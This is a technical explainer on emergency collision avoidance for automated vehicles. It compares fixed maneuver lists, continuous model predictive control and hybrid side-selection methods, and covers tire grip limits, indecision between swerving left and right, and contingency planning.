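| Parked car pulls out | Swerving | 7–33% | 1% |
| Group of pedestrians crosses at a junction | Braking | 93.5–97.5% | 4% |

The vehicles learned to change lanes in the first three emergencies and to brake in the fourth. But the researchers had chosen these maneuvers in advance and set the safety network's reward to favor them. The experiment shows that the network can carry out a suitable maneuver, but is weaker evidence that it can work out which one is suitable.

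In *Red-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Braking Scenario*, the same group (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later tested the trained vehicles against surrounding vehicles trained to get in the way without breaking traffic rules. The collision rate rose from 5% to 75% with one such vehicle and to 85% with several. The policy had never trained against opponents like these, so the result mostly shows how poorly it coped with unfamiliar behavior. The researchers plan to replace the discrete actions with continuous ones to allow more precise maneuvers.

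### What a short list gains and loses

A planner can compare four maneuvers almost instantly, and engineers can record why it chose one. They can also test each maneuver on a track at different speeds and on different surfaces. This testing is practical only if the planner commits to whole maneuvers. A policy that picks one of 23 small actions every tenth of a second can produce about 40 trillion sequences in one second, far too many to test.

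The main drawback of choosing from a list is that the vehicle can't use any maneuver that isn't on it. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) compares learning methods in five simulated driving scenarios. Every method that used coarse actions, such as "left lane" and "right lane", still had some collisions. In a scenario with two controlled vehicles and one obstacle vehicle, the paper's own method, which uses continuous actions, had a collision rate of 2.9%. That was 40% lower than one discrete method's rate and 97% lower than another's. However, the other methods still did worse when the researchers gave them continuous actions too. The paper attributes its method's advantage mainly to how the method works out which vehicle's action led to a good result. A longer list or a continuous range of actions therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions.

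### Why a decision can take too long

A planner that must go left or right also has to decide in time. Lamport (1984) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that no physical system can guarantee this, because there is no upper limit on how long a discrete decision might take if it depends on an input that can vary continuously. The name comes from a fable about a donkey that starves midway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

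In one of Lamport's examples, a driver approaches a tree in the middle of the road and must pass it on the left or the right. Suppose the driver keeps the same speed. Let $x$ be the car's sideways position at the start and $f(x)$ its sideways position when it reaches the tree.

1. If the car starts far enough to the left, it passes on the left. If it starts far enough to the right, it passes on the right.
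2. The car and driver together are a physical system, so a small enough change in $x$ changes $f(x)$ only slightly.
3. As $x$ moves from left to right, $f(x)$ therefore has to pass through every position in between, including the tree's.
4. The tree has some width, so a whole range of starting positions leads to a crash.

A more decisive driver makes this range smaller but never eliminates it. If moving the starting position by one millimeter changes a clear pass on the left into a clear pass on the right, the range is less than a millimeter wide. Lamport says that such accidents are very unlikely, but that nobody knows whether they happen once in an eon or once a year. Investigators are unlikely to blame indecision if they have never considered it as a cause.

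A rule for undecided cases, such as "if in doubt, go right", doesn't solve the problem, because the driver still has to decide whether there is any doubt, and doubt also varies continuously. The driver can then get stuck between "clearly left" and "in doubt" instead of between left and right. Lamport's argument relies only on continuity, so it applies however the driver makes the decision.

Random noise doesn't rule out indecision either. It prevents anyone from deliberately putting the driver in the undecided position, but the driver can still end up there by accident. Similarly, small vibrations make it impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge on purpose, but if the ball lands near the edge by chance, a vibration is as likely to keep it there as to knock it off.

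Always passing on the right would remove the decision, but it would be a poor rule for a tree at the right-hand edge of the road. Lamport's solution is to let the driver stop. The more directly the car is heading for the tree, the more the driver slows down, so a car heading straight for it stops before reaching it. Unlike a rule for undecided cases, this doesn't require a yes-or-no decision about whether to stop, because the speed varies with the car's path. As $x$ changes, the car's position can now shift from one side of the tree to the other by passing in front of it instead of through it.

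Once the car has stopped, the driver has unlimited time to choose a side. In theory the driver could sit there forever, but Lamport considers this much less likely than hitting the tree while trying to decide at full speed.

This option exists only before the last point to brake. In the street scene, the vehicle needs about 16.5 m to stop, including delays, and the pedestrian is 20 m away, so it can travel another 3.5 m, or a quarter of a second, before it is too late to stop. Braking gently while the planner compares the two sides would extend this time. A vehicle that has passed the last point to brake and is relying on a swerve has a fixed time to choose.

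### Flipping between sides

A digital planner compares two stored numbers, which takes a fixed time and always produces a result, so it doesn't hesitate the way a driver does. Lamport's problem can still occur in the electronics, for example when a computer reads a signal just as it is changing and gets a voltage halfway between those for 0 and 1. But with good circuit design, the chance that the signal stays unresolved falls exponentially with the time allowed, so a short extra wait makes it negligible.

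*Computable decision making on the reals and other spaces* (Sherman, Chlipala and colleagues, 2018) studies the same limit in programs that calculate with exact real numbers. Such a program can't give a single, predictable yes-or-no answer for every input unless that answer is always the same. One solution is to accept either answer near the boundary. If $d$ is the penalty for going left minus the penalty for going right, the program may choose right whenever $d > -\varepsilon$ and left whenever $d < \varepsilon$. Every value of $d$ then has an acceptable answer, but values between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ have two, and the program might not give the same one each time.

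This does no harm in a single decision, because the two sides are about equally good. But a vehicle's planner repeats the decision many times a second with slightly different sensor data, so it can choose left in one cycle and right in the next.

Suppose the planner updates every 0.1 seconds and the vehicle can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s². If it steers left for one second, it moves 2.5 m sideways. If it alternates between left and right at each update, it moves only 0.25 m and hits a pedestrian it could have passed on either side. De Groot and colleagues warn that frequent switching can cause collisions even if the planner picks the best-scoring path every time.

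Even one late change of direction wastes time and distance. If the vehicle steers left for 0.4 seconds and then switches to the right, it drifts 0.8 m to the left before the sideways motion stops. At 50 km/h, it travels 19 m before it gets back to its original line, almost 1.4 seconds after the swerve began.

A planner can also keep postponing the choice. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes "paralysis" in robots that have two nearly equal paths and a small penalty for committing to either. Waiting one more cycle always scores slightly better than committing, so the robot never moves. A stationary robot only loses time, but a moving car gets closer to the obstacle with every cycle, so its planner has to penalize waiting more as the deadline approaches.

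### Keeping the previous choice

The usual remedy for flipping is to keep the previous side unless the other is clearly better. Lee, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control*, use such a rule in a controller that calculates the cost of passing obstacles on different sides. It keeps the previous side if

$$J_{\text{prev}} \le J_{\text{best}} + 0.2\,\max\!\left(\frac{J_{\text{prev}} + J_{\text{best}}}{2},\; 1\right)$$

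where $J_{\text{prev}}$ is the cost of the previous side and $J_{\text{best}}$ is the cost of the best option. The controller tolerates a difference of up to 0.2 times the average of the two costs. If that average is below one unit, it uses one unit instead.

If the new side has a cost of 100 and the old side 110, the difference is 10. The tolerance is 20% of the average cost, or 21, so the vehicle keeps the old side. If the old side has a cost of 130, the difference is 30 and the tolerance is 23, so the vehicle switches. It switches once the old side's cost exceeds about 122. After a switch, the rule favors the new side, so small errors in the costs can't immediately reverse the decision.

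The minimum of one unit matters when both sides have low costs. With costs of 0.25 and 0.10, the minimum raises the tolerance from 0.035 to 0.2, so the vehicle keeps its current side instead of switching over a trivial difference of 0.15.

De Groot and colleagues multiply the cost of the side the robot chose previously by 0.75, then choose the side with the lowest cost. If the new side's cost is 100, the robot switches only when the old side's cost is above about 133. The researchers also tested other values. A robot that always kept its side when possible took longer to reach its goal, while one with no preference was indecisive and more often failed to find a workable path. *SHINE* (2024) applies a similar reduction for a robot moving through crowds.

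*Hybrid Feedback Control Design for Non-Convex Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) applies the same idea to switching between heading for a goal and following the edge of an obstacle. The robot starts and stops following the edge under different conditions, which prevents endless switching. It also has to go around the obstacle in one direction so that it doesn't retrace its path.

To keep to the side it chose earlier, the planner has to identify the same obstacle in each cycle. Lee and colleagues' controller runs every 0.2 seconds and matches an obstacle to the nearest stored position within 1.5 m. This works for their simulated obstacles, which move at no more than 2 m/s. A car at 50 km/h moves 2.8 m between cycles, so the controller would treat it as a new obstacle with no previously chosen side. In fast traffic, the planner would have to match obstacles by their predicted positions instead.

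The evidence for these rules comes from slow vehicles. Lee and colleagues' simulated vehicle has a target speed of 2.5 m/s and receives exact positions, so their tests don't include the sensor noise that typically causes flipping between maneuvers. They also didn't test the controller without the rule. De Groot and colleagues varied the preference, but they used a small robot among pedestrians. Neither team tested an emergency swerve at road speed.

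### When keeping the old side is dangerous

The side a planner chose earlier can become the wrong one if an obstacle moves. *Online Motion Planning Over Multiple Homotopy Classes with Gaussian Process Inference* (2019) describes a robot that plans to pass a moving obstacle on the right. As the obstacle approaches, a planner that only adjusts its current path pushes that path further into a corner, until it leads to several collisions. A planner that also keeps updating a path on the left can switch to that path and escape. In de Groot and colleagues' laboratory tests, when a pedestrian changed sides while approaching the robot, the robot also switched sides and passed smoothly.

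New information can also rule out a side. In one of Lee and colleagues' simulations, the vehicle plans to pass an obstacle on the right until the controller accounts for a second obstacle and calculates that the gap between the two is too narrow. The difference in cost between the two sides is then large enough for the vehicle to switch to the left.

But the rule can select a better side only if the planner has evaluated it. To save computing time, one version of the controller compares only the previous side and one suggested by a neural network. When the researchers used simpler networks that ignored the gaps between obstacles, both candidates could be on the blocked side. The vehicle then stopped in front of the gap and stayed there until the simulation timed out. At 2.5 m/s it had room to stop, but a car that made the same mistake when it was too late to stop would crash.

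If the cost combines safety with comfort and progress, a serious increase in collision risk could fall within a 20% tolerance. Lee and colleagues reduce this danger with a very large penalty for violating the safety constraints. Missing a required clearance by 1 cm adds about 550 to the cost at each step of the plan, so the total cost of an unsafe side quickly exceeds that of a safe one.

This protection is weaker when both sides are unsafe. If the old side has a cost of 12,000 and the new one 10,000, the difference is within the tolerance of 2,200, so the vehicle keeps the more dangerous side. The tolerance grows with the costs, so the rule allows the largest differences in the worst emergencies. A safer design would apply the preference only when both sides pass a safety check, and choose the lower-risk side if neither does. It would also have to account for the time and grip needed to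 change direction, because the vehicle may no longer be able to reach a side that was open when the swerve began.

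## Blending braking and steering continuously

Some controllers treat braking and steering as continuous quantities and can use any mix that the tires allow. A planner with a fixed list of maneuvers can brake at half force while steering hard only if an engineer has put that combination on the list.

### The grip circle

The grip limit on a mix of braking and steering is

$$a_x^2 + a_y^2 \le (\mu g)^2$$

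where $a_x$ is the braking deceleration, $a_y$ is the sideways acceleration, $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². On a graph with braking on one axis and steering on the other, the possible mixes fill a circle of radius $\mu g$.

On a dry road with $\mu = 1$, a car steering with a lateral acceleration of 7 m/s² can still brake at $\sqrt{9.81^2 - 7^2} \approx 6.9$ m/s², so it can use about 70% of its full steering and braking at the same time.

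| Braking (m/s²) | Steering still available (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| 9.81 | 0 |
| 9.0 | 3.9 |
| 8.0 | 5.7 |
| 6.9 | 7.0 |
| 5.0 | 8.4 |
| 2.5 | 9.5 |
| 0 | 9.81 |

Because the limit is a circle, a car braking or steering at the limit can add some of the other maneuver with only a small reduction in the first. A car that eases its braking from 9.81 to 9 m/s² loses 8% of its deceleration but can then use 40% of its maximum sideways acceleration. Braking at 2.5 m/s² during a hard swerve reduces the sideways acceleration by only 3%.

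On packed snow with $\mu = 0.25$, the radius shrinks to about 2.5 m/s², so using 2 m/s² for steering leaves only 1.4 m/s² for braking. A controller set up for a dry road would command several times the acceleration the tires could deliver, and the car would slide.

### Weight transfer and skidding

The circle treats the whole car as a single point. In a real car, each axle has its own limit, which depends on how much weight presses on it. *Spatial Envelope MPC* and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) both calculate the greatest sideways force at an axle as

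$$F_{y,\max} = \sqrt{(\mu F_z)^2 - F_x^2}$$

where $F_z$ is the load on the axle and $F_x$ is its braking force.

When a car brakes with deceleration $a_x$, a load of $m a_x h / L$ shifts from the rear axle to the front, where $m$ is the car's mass, $h$ is the height of its center of mass, and $L$ is the distance between its axles. For example, a 1,500 kg car with its center of mass 0.55 m above the road and its axles 2.7 m apart might carry about 7,400 N on each axle at rest. When it brakes at 8 m/s², the front axle carries 9,800 N and the rear 4,900 N.

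With a friction coefficient of 0.9, the rear tires can now produce 4,400 N in total. The car needs 12,000 N to brake this hard. If the brakes split that equally between the axles, the rear tires would have to supply 6,000 N, which is more than they can, so the rear wheels would lock and the back of the car could swing around. If the rear brakes supply only 30% of the force, the rear tires have about 2,600 N left to keep the back of the car from sliding sideways.

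If the front tires slide first, the car keeps going straight despite the steering. If the rear tires slide first, the car turns too sharply and may spin, which is the greater danger when a car brakes in the middle of a swerve.

*Spatial Envelope MPC* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared a vehicle model that includes these effects with simpler ones. A model without the grip circle reduced computing time by 7 milliseconds, and one without the circle or weight transfer reduced it by 3. Both overestimated how fast the car could take corners, an error too serious to justify the small reduction in computing time.

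Controllers can also try to prevent skids. *Diffusion-Residual Model Predictive Steering Control for Vehicle Stabilization* (2026) describes a "stable-handling envelope", a range of turning rates and sideslip angles (the difference between the direction the car points and the direction it travels) within which the tires still respond to the controls. The range depends on the car's mass, its tires and the road, so a controller with the wrong values for these will set the wrong limits.

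### When braking helps a swerve

Gao, Gordon and Lidberg, in *Optimal control of brakes and steering for autonomous collision avoidance*, calculate the best mix of braking and steering for a car modeled as a point. The car is traveling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with a friction coefficient of 0.9, and it must move 3.8 m sideways to pass a stationary vehicle. After passing, it keeps drifting sideways until the tires can stop the drift, and this overshoot may carry it into another lane.

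| Strategy | Distance to the obstacle | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking, no steering | 51 m | None |
| Full steering, no braking | 27.6 m | 3.7 m |
| Best constant mix | 27.3 m | 3.6 m |
| Best changing mix | 30 m | 1.2 m |
| Best changing mix | 36 m | Negligible |

The best constant mix combines 8.5 m/s² of lateral acceleration with 2.5 m/s² of braking, and it needs only about 0.3 m less distance than steering alone. The paper's text gives 25.8 m for this mix, but that figure is for a friction coefficient of 1. With the coefficient of 0.9 used in the other rows, the same equations of motion give 27.3 m, and the paper's graph shows no solution below that distance.

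At this speed, braking therefore hardly delays the last point at which the car can steer clear, but it reduces the space the car needs past the obstacle. With 30 m available, a changing mix of braking and steering cuts the overshoot by more than two meters. With 36 m, which is still 15 m too short for a full stop, the car can move over and stay in the next lane.

When the mix of braking and steering changes continuously, the tires exert their maximum force throughout, but the direction of that force rotates. The force first pushes the car mostly sideways toward the free lane, then slows it down, and finally pushes it the other way to stop its sideways motion.

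Gao and colleagues ran the 30 m plan on a more detailed simulated car with four separately braked wheels. The controller kept the sideslip angle below 6 degrees. For about 0.3 seconds, the rear tires braked less than the controller had requested, because its design assumed that the grip at each tire was known perfectly. The researchers calculated the plan in advance and assumed that the next lane was free.

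Braking helps more in gentler swerves. Ingólfsson and Bhardwaj (2019), in *Combined Braking and Steering Maneuvers for Collision Avoidance*, simulated a car that brakes and steers together until it has slowed to a chosen speed, then releases the brakes and only steers. They searched for the release speed that allowed the car to start latest:

- At 100 km/h toward a stationary obstacle directly ahead, the best release speed was 60 km/h.
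- At 100 km/h with only 5% of the car's width overlapping the obstacle, it was 95 km/h, so the car needed only a touch of the brakes.
- At 70 km/h toward an obstacle directly ahead, the car did best by braking all the way to a stop.

Steering without braking was never the best choice against a stationary obstacle. Even light braking shifts weight onto the front wheels, so the car begins to turn sooner. Standard vehicle models that ignored this effect underestimated how far the car would move sideways.

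In another comparison, each maneuver started when a reference emergency braking system would have acted. At 60 km/h and above, braking alone was too late, and steering alone worked only for overlaps of up to 25% of the car's width. The combined maneuver avoided every collision at 60 and 70 km/h. At 80 km/h and above, it worked for overlaps of up to 50%.

But Ingólfsson and Bhardwaj aimed to keep the sideways acceleration to about 2.5 m/s² for passenger comfort. The grip circle shows that a car steering this gently on a dry road can still brake at 9.5 m/s², so braking and steering hardly competed for grip in these tests. A car swerving at 9 m/s² could brake at only 3.9 m/s².

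Combining braking and steering also helps less in some situations. At low speed, the simulated car gained nothing over braking alone. When it had drifted into the path of an oncoming car, braking while swerving back helped only a little, because a car that slows too much may still be in the wrong lane when the other one arrives. With a crossing pedestrian, the steering direction mattered more. The car could wait much longer before acting if it steered behind her than if it steered in front, assuming she kept walking at the same speed.

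### How model predictive control finds the mix

The best mix depends on the speed, the road surface, the overlap and the space available, so a fixed recipe can't cover every case. Model predictive control (MPC) calculates a new mix for each situation by optimizing a short future trajectory, carrying out its first part and then optimizing again. It works in a loop:

1. **Measure the current state.** This includes the vehicle's position, speed, heading and rate of turn.
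2. **Predict the motion.** A vehicle model calculates where a sequence of braking and steering commands would take the vehicle. Yu and colleagues' controller looks 6.75 seconds ahead, with 15 steps of 0.15 seconds followed by nine of half a second.
3. **Calculate the cost.** The cost adds up penalties for things the engineers want to avoid, such as getting close to an obstacle, sliding sideways or steering abruptly.
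4. **Apply the constraints.** These include the grip limit, the speed of the steering motor and the edges of the drivable area.
5. **Solve.** The solver changes the commands in small steps that lower the cost, until no small change helps or it runs out of time.
6. **Act and replan.** The vehicle carries out the first part of the plan, and the loop starts again from its new position.

Replanning matters because the car's actual path can drift from the predicted one. When Yu and colleagues compared their model with recordings from a real car, the predicted path was off by up to 45 cm in a hairpin and 61 cm in a fast turn. Either error could cause a collision in a swerve planned to leave a 20 cm gap, unless the car corrected its path along the way.

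In a simulated test of the controller, a stationary car appeared 35 m ahead of a vehicle traveling at 35 m/s (126 km/h) on a curved highway. Even on a dry road, a full stop would have taken more than 60 m. The controller changed lanes and slowed the vehicle to 20 m/s, the target speed in its cost function. At about two seconds, it braked less hard than it could have and used the spare grip to steady the vehicle in its new lane. This behavior followed from the cost function and the grip constraint rather than from a rule written by the engineers.

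Each plan took an average of 30.5 milliseconds to compute on a desktop computer. In track tests with a real car and a laptop running on battery power, the average was 64 to 71 milliseconds. In those tests, 64 of 1,158 attempts reached the 100-millisecond cutoff, and the car continued with its last successful plan. That is reasonable on a racetrack, where the edges don't move, but the last successful plan may lead the car straight into a pedestrian who has just stepped out. The track tests had no sudden obstacles, so they don't show how the controller would respond to one.

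### How the weights choose the maneuver

The engineers have to decide how much each penalty counts. Gharavi, Baldi and colleagues (2026), in *Dodging the Moose*, use four penalties at each predicted step:

$$J = \eta_1 J_{\text{safe}} + \eta_2 J_{\text{stable}} + \eta_3 J_{\text{brake}} + \eta_4 J_{\text{steer}}$$

- $J_{\text{safe}}$ penalizes paths that come too close to a boundary drawn around the obstacle.
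- $J_{\text{stable}}$ is the ratio of sideways to forward speed, which discourages sliding.
- $J_{\text{brake}}$ is the difference from the desired speed.
- $J_{\text{steer}}$ is the sideways acceleration.

The four weights $\eta$ add up to 1. In a small worked example, a car is traveling at 5 m/s with an obstacle 1 m ahead, and the controller plans two steps:

| Weights (safe, stable, brake, steer) | Braking | Steering |
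|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | None | 53% of maximum |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.05, 0.20 | 35% of maximum | 100% of maximum |

The car and the obstacle are the same in both rows. With equal weights, keeping the desired speed counts as much as staying clear of the obstacle, so the controller doesn't brake. With a weight of 0.5 on safety and 0.05 on speed, it steers as hard as it can and uses about a third of the available braking.

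This planner limits braking and steering separately but doesn't limit the total grip they use together. If full braking and full steering each needed all the available grip, the second answer would require about 6% more grip than the tires could supply. A separate controller then has to turn the plan into something the car can do.

Weights that suit one vehicle can be wrong for another. *Multimodal Trajectory Planning for Surface Vehicles using Turning Circle-based Control Barrier Functions* (Lee, 2026) puts a high weight on keeping speed, because a ship that slows down can get stuck behind a slower one, and other crews notice a change of course more easily than a change of speed. In a car approaching a pedestrian, the same setting would discourage braking, which is often the safest response.

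### A sudden obstacle and a slow solver

Gharavi and colleagues also tested their planner on a real vehicle, a 925 kg experimental electric car. They used a version of the moose test, in which a stationary obstacle suddenly appears ahead. The test speeds were 5, 6 and 7 m/s, or 18 to 25 km/h. The planner received the obstacle's position between 1.4 and 5 seconds before the car would reach it.

The onboard computer was slow, so the researchers stopped the solver after ten iterations or 100 evaluations of the objective function. They measured difficulty by dividing the sideways movement the car needed by the most it could achieve in the time left. At 6 m/s, this ratio was 0.35 to 0.4, so the car could move much farther than it needed to, but MPC on its own still steered far more sharply than necessary. In the hardest case, at 7 m/s with 1.4 seconds of warning, the ratio was 0.95, and MPC found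 no workable plan.

Adding a much simpler planner prevented the failure in that run. This planner calculates how far the car would move sideways if it turned its wheels as fast and as far as possible without braking. It doesn't search through alternatives, so it doesn't need a good starting guess. A weighting function combines the two planners' outputs, giving more weight to the simple one when MPC is close to the steering limit or hasn't finished in time. In the hardest case, the simple planner steered the car around the obstacle at close to the car's steering limit. In easier cases, the combination steered more smoothly than MPC alone.

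The tests provide little evidence about whether steering was the right choice. At 7 m/s, an ordinary car braking fully can stop in about 3 m, and the obstacle was almost 10 m away. In several runs the planner sped the car up, because the wheels could turn only so far and a faster car moves farther sideways at the same steering angle. On a street, speeding up toward a pedestrian would be hard to justify when the car could stop.

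MPC may have failed for another reason besides lack of computing power. The boundary in its safety penalty assumes that the car will already be halfway across when it is four seconds from the obstacle. With 1.4 seconds of warning, the car was already far behind that schedule when planning began.

The solver's starting guess was another problem. MPC usually starts from its previous solution, shifted forward by one time step. Engineers call this a warm start. In normal driving, the road changes little in a fifth of a second, so the old plan needs only small corrections.

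When an obstacle appears suddenly, the old plan goes straight through it. The solver then has to turn a plan for driving straight ahead into a near-maximum swerve, and ten rounds of small corrections may not be enough. If the obstacle is exactly in the middle of the path, small shifts to the left and right may lower the objective function equally. Its slope is then zero, so a solver that follows the slope can't choose a side.

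Gharavi and colleagues argue that the practical remedy is a better starting guess, one that resembles a skilled driver's reaction. The computer in their car did not have time to try several starting guesses.

### Why the optimizer still has to pick a side

Even though continuous optimization lets the planned path take any shape, the vehicle must still choose between left and right, because a path to the left of a pedestrian can't be shifted gradually to the right without passing through her. Mathematicians put two paths with the same start and end in the same homotopy class if one can be bent gradually into the other without touching an obstacle, so paths on different sides of the pedestrian belong to different classes.

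A solver that improves its plan in small steps therefore usually stays on the side where it starts. Suppose the cost is 40 for passing on the left, 10 for passing on the right and 1,000 for hitting the pedestrian. If the starting guess runs 10 cm to the left of her center, each small shift farther left lowers the cost, until the solver stops at 40. To reach the better side, it would first have to accept plans with a cost of nearly 1,000. Engineers call this solution a local minimum because it is better than all similar plans but not the best overall.

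The side the vehicle swerves toward can then depend on something irrelevant. If the vehicle was drifting slightly left when the pedestrian stepped out, the solver could steer it left toward an oncoming car even though the right side was clear.

Averaging a path that passes the pedestrian on the left with one that passes on the right would produce a path that hits the pedestrian, because the problem isn't convex. In a convex problem, any point between two acceptable solutions is also acceptable, and solvers handle such problems reliably. Börve, Murgovski and Laine (2025) point out in *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* that collision-avoidance constraints are often non-convex, which makes them difficult for numerical solvers.

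In Yu and colleagues' highway simulation, the vehicle mostly doesn't have to choose a side, since one lane is blocked and it moves into the other. On a street with space on both sides of the obstacle, another part of the system has to choose the side before the solver starts, or the solver has to try both.

### Optimizing on each side separately

Hybrid methods treat which side to pass on as a discrete choice and everything else as continuous. For example, the planner by de Groot and colleagues finds several routes around pedestrians and optimizes each one. Lee developed a version for ships that doesn't need to find the routes first, because the safety constraint determines the side.

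For each side, the controller calculates the circle that the vehicle would follow if it turned that way as sharply as it could. The constraint requires the obstacle to stay outside this circle:

$$h = d - (r_{\text{obstacle}} + r_{\text{vehicle}} + R) \ge 0$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the center of the turning circle to the center of the obstacle, $R$ is the turning radius, and the other two terms are the radii of the obstacle and of the safety zone around the vehicle. As long as $h$ is positive, the vehicle can still escape by turning to that side. Another condition limits how quickly $h$ can shrink from one step to the next, so the vehicle has to start turning before $h$ reaches zero.

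Lee and colleagues use the same constraint in their simulated ground vehicle. At its target speed of 2.5 m/s, the padded turning radius is 6.25 m, the vehicle's radius is 1.2 m and the controller adds a buffer of 0.5 m. If an obstacle with a radius of 1 m is directly ahead, the vehicle can steer past it on either side until the obstacle's center is 6.4 m away. If the obstacle is 1 m to the left of the vehicle's line, the last point to steer differs by side, at 7.2 m for passing on the left and 5.2 m for passing on the right.

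With one obstacle, the controller solves two optimization problems, one for each side, and compares their objective values. With $N$ obstacles, there are $2^N$ combinations of sides and a problem to solve for each, so four obstacles require 16 problems and ten require 1,024. This approach is called multimodal control. In Lee's simulations of ships among moving traffic, it succeeded more often than controllers that tried only one combination, at every traffic density tested.

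The problems are independent, so a computer with enough processor cores can solve them at the same time. This gives an answer sooner but doesn't reduce the total computation, and a vehicle's computer may not have 16 cores available.

Lee and colleagues reduce the computation with SideNet-MPC. They ran the full multimodal controller in 210 simulated drives and recorded the best combination of sides at almost 78,000 moments. They then trained a neural network to predict that combination from the positions and motion of the obstacles. The controller solves the problem for the predicted combination and, if it is different, for the combination used in the previous cycle. It then chooses between them using the rule that favors the previous choice. It therefore solves at most two problems per cycle, however many obstacles there are.

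The network also needs as input the width that each gap between obstacles will have when the vehicle arrives. In one test, the researchers gradually moved two obstacles apart. The vehicle needed a gap of 3.4 m, including its buffer. Both the network and the full controller switched from going around the pair to going between them when the gap was between 3.2 and 3.5 m. Networks without information about each gap never switched.

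The researchers compared the controllers in 100 simulated runs with identical traffic:

| | Full multimodal control | SideNet-MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Problems per cycle | 16 | At most 2 |
| Successful runs | 97 | 90 |
| Average computing time | 35.5 ms on 16 threads | 18.6 ms on one thread |

SideNet-MPC failed in 10 of 100 runs, compared with 3 for the full controller, which gives it 93% of the full controller's success rate. Simpler networks succeeded in 80 to 83 runs, a difference too small to be conclusive with 100 runs.

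SideNet-MPC needs one processor thread instead of 16, which would make it much easier to run on a car's computer alongside its other software. This matters more than the time saved. At 50 km/h, a car travels about half a meter in 35.5 milliseconds and a quarter of a meter in 18.6, so either controller would be fast enough for most emergencies.

A wrong suggestion from the network can't control the vehicle directly, because every command comes from an optimization with safety constraints. However, if the solver can't satisfy those constraints, it may violate them for a large penalty. If it finds no acceptable solution for either combination, the vehicle carries out the last one it tried, with no backup plan. Accounting for other drivers' choices would also add computation, since a planner that hedges over several possible futures has more trajectories to optimize.

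The simulated vehicle also can't accelerate or brake at more than 1 m/s², and its model doesn't simulate loss of tire grip. Yu and colleagues' controller accounts for tire grip, but its simulated emergency had only one lane to escape into. Neither test required a controller to choose which side to steer toward at road speed while braking and steering at the grip limit.

The three approaches compare as follows:

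| | Fixed list | Continuous optimization | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it selects a maneuver | Compares whole maneuvers or sampled paths | Improves one trajectory in small steps | Optimizes a trajectory for each combination of sides it considers |
| Mixing braking and steering | Only the mixes on the list | Any mix within the constraints | Any mix within the constraints |
| Left or right | Explicit choice | Usually the side of the starting guess | Explicit comparison of costs |
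| Computing | Very little for a short list | 30.5 ms on average in Yu and colleagues' simulated emergency | Up to $2^N$ problems, or at most two with SideNet-MPC |
| Typical failure | The best maneuver isn't on the list | The solver runs out of time or settles on the worse side | The better side isn't among the candidates |
| Checking by engineers | They can test each maneuver separately | They have to test how the weights interact | They can record the side and its cost, but still have to test the weights |
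| Tests closest to an emergency | Simulated road emergencies, such as a pedestrian stepping out of a blind spot | A simulated swerve at 126 km/h and a real car at up to 25 km/h | A simulated vehicle at about 9 km/h and a small robot among pedestrians |

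## Keeping a safe fallback available

A fallback maneuver is a plan prepared in advance that brings the vehicle to a safe state if the intended plan fails. Some planners let the vehicle continue only while it has a fallback available. As long as the planner's assumptions hold, the vehicle slows down or changes course before it loses its last safe option, so it never has to choose between two people it might hit.

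### Situations with no way out

A crash can become unavoidable well before the impact. *Inevitable collision states*, by Fraichard and Asama, defines such a state as one in which a robot eventually hits an obstacle whatever path it follows. The state includes speed as well as position. LaValle's planning textbook, under *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle going 100 km/h two meters from a large wall. At low speed, a crash is inevitable only if the vehicle is almost touching the wall, but the region where a crash is inevitable grows dramatically as the speed rises.

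In the street scene, the vehicle can only brake. Using the same Bosch figures, it needs 16.5 m to stop from 50 km/h but only 7.3 m from 30 km/h. If the pedestrian stops in its path within its stopping distance, the vehicle will hit her. She could step out from behind the van at any moment, so the vehicle can only rule out such a collision by slowing down before she appears.

In *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark that inserts sudden hazards into recorded drives, braking at up to 8 m/s² with a look-ahead time of half a second could not prevent a collision in 22% of the cases from one dataset and 28% from another. With longer look-ahead times, braking could always prevent a collision. The calculation didn't include steering, which might have prevented some of the collisions that braking could not.

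*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), points out that a planner can't prevent a crash if it reacts only once the crash has become unavoidable. The planner has to consider a hazard while it is still only a possibility.

### Planning for two futures at once

A contingency planner prepares a separate response to each thing that might happen, but all the responses begin with the same action. The vehicle carries out that shared part first and picks a branch once it can tell which future is occurring. *RACP* (2024) writes the problem as

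$$\min_{\tau}\; J_{\text{shared}}(\tau_{0:t_b}) + \sum_{\lambda} p(\lambda)\,J_{\text{branch}}(\tau_{t_b:T},\lambda)$$

Here $\tau$ is the plan, $t_b$ is the time at which the branches separate, $T$ is the end of the plan and $p(\lambda)$ is the probability that the other road user has intention $\lambda$. The branches must be identical before $t_b$ because the vehicle doesn't yet have the information it needs to choose between them.

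Suppose an automated vehicle is traveling at 50 km/h and a pedestrian 25 m ahead is walking toward the curb. She may stop there or continue into the road, and the software will be able to tell which in one second. The vehicle can brake at up to 8 m/s². Ignoring brake lag, it has these choices for the first second:

| Braking in the first second | Speed afterwards | Braking needed if she continues | Time lost if she stops |
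|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 km/h | 8.7 m/s² (not possible) | None |
| 2 m/s² | 43 km/h | 5.8 m/s² | 0.14 s |
| 3.9 m/s² | 36 km/h | 3.9 m/s² | 0.41 s |

The last column assumes that the vehicle accelerates back to 50 km/h at 2 m/s². The hedge, in the middle row, slows the vehicle noticeably but mildly and delays the passengers by about a seventh of a second. If the pedestrian does step out, the vehicle still has to brake hard, though well within its braking limit. Assuming from the start that she will step out makes the stop gentler if she does, but slows the vehicle twice as much if she waits at the curb.

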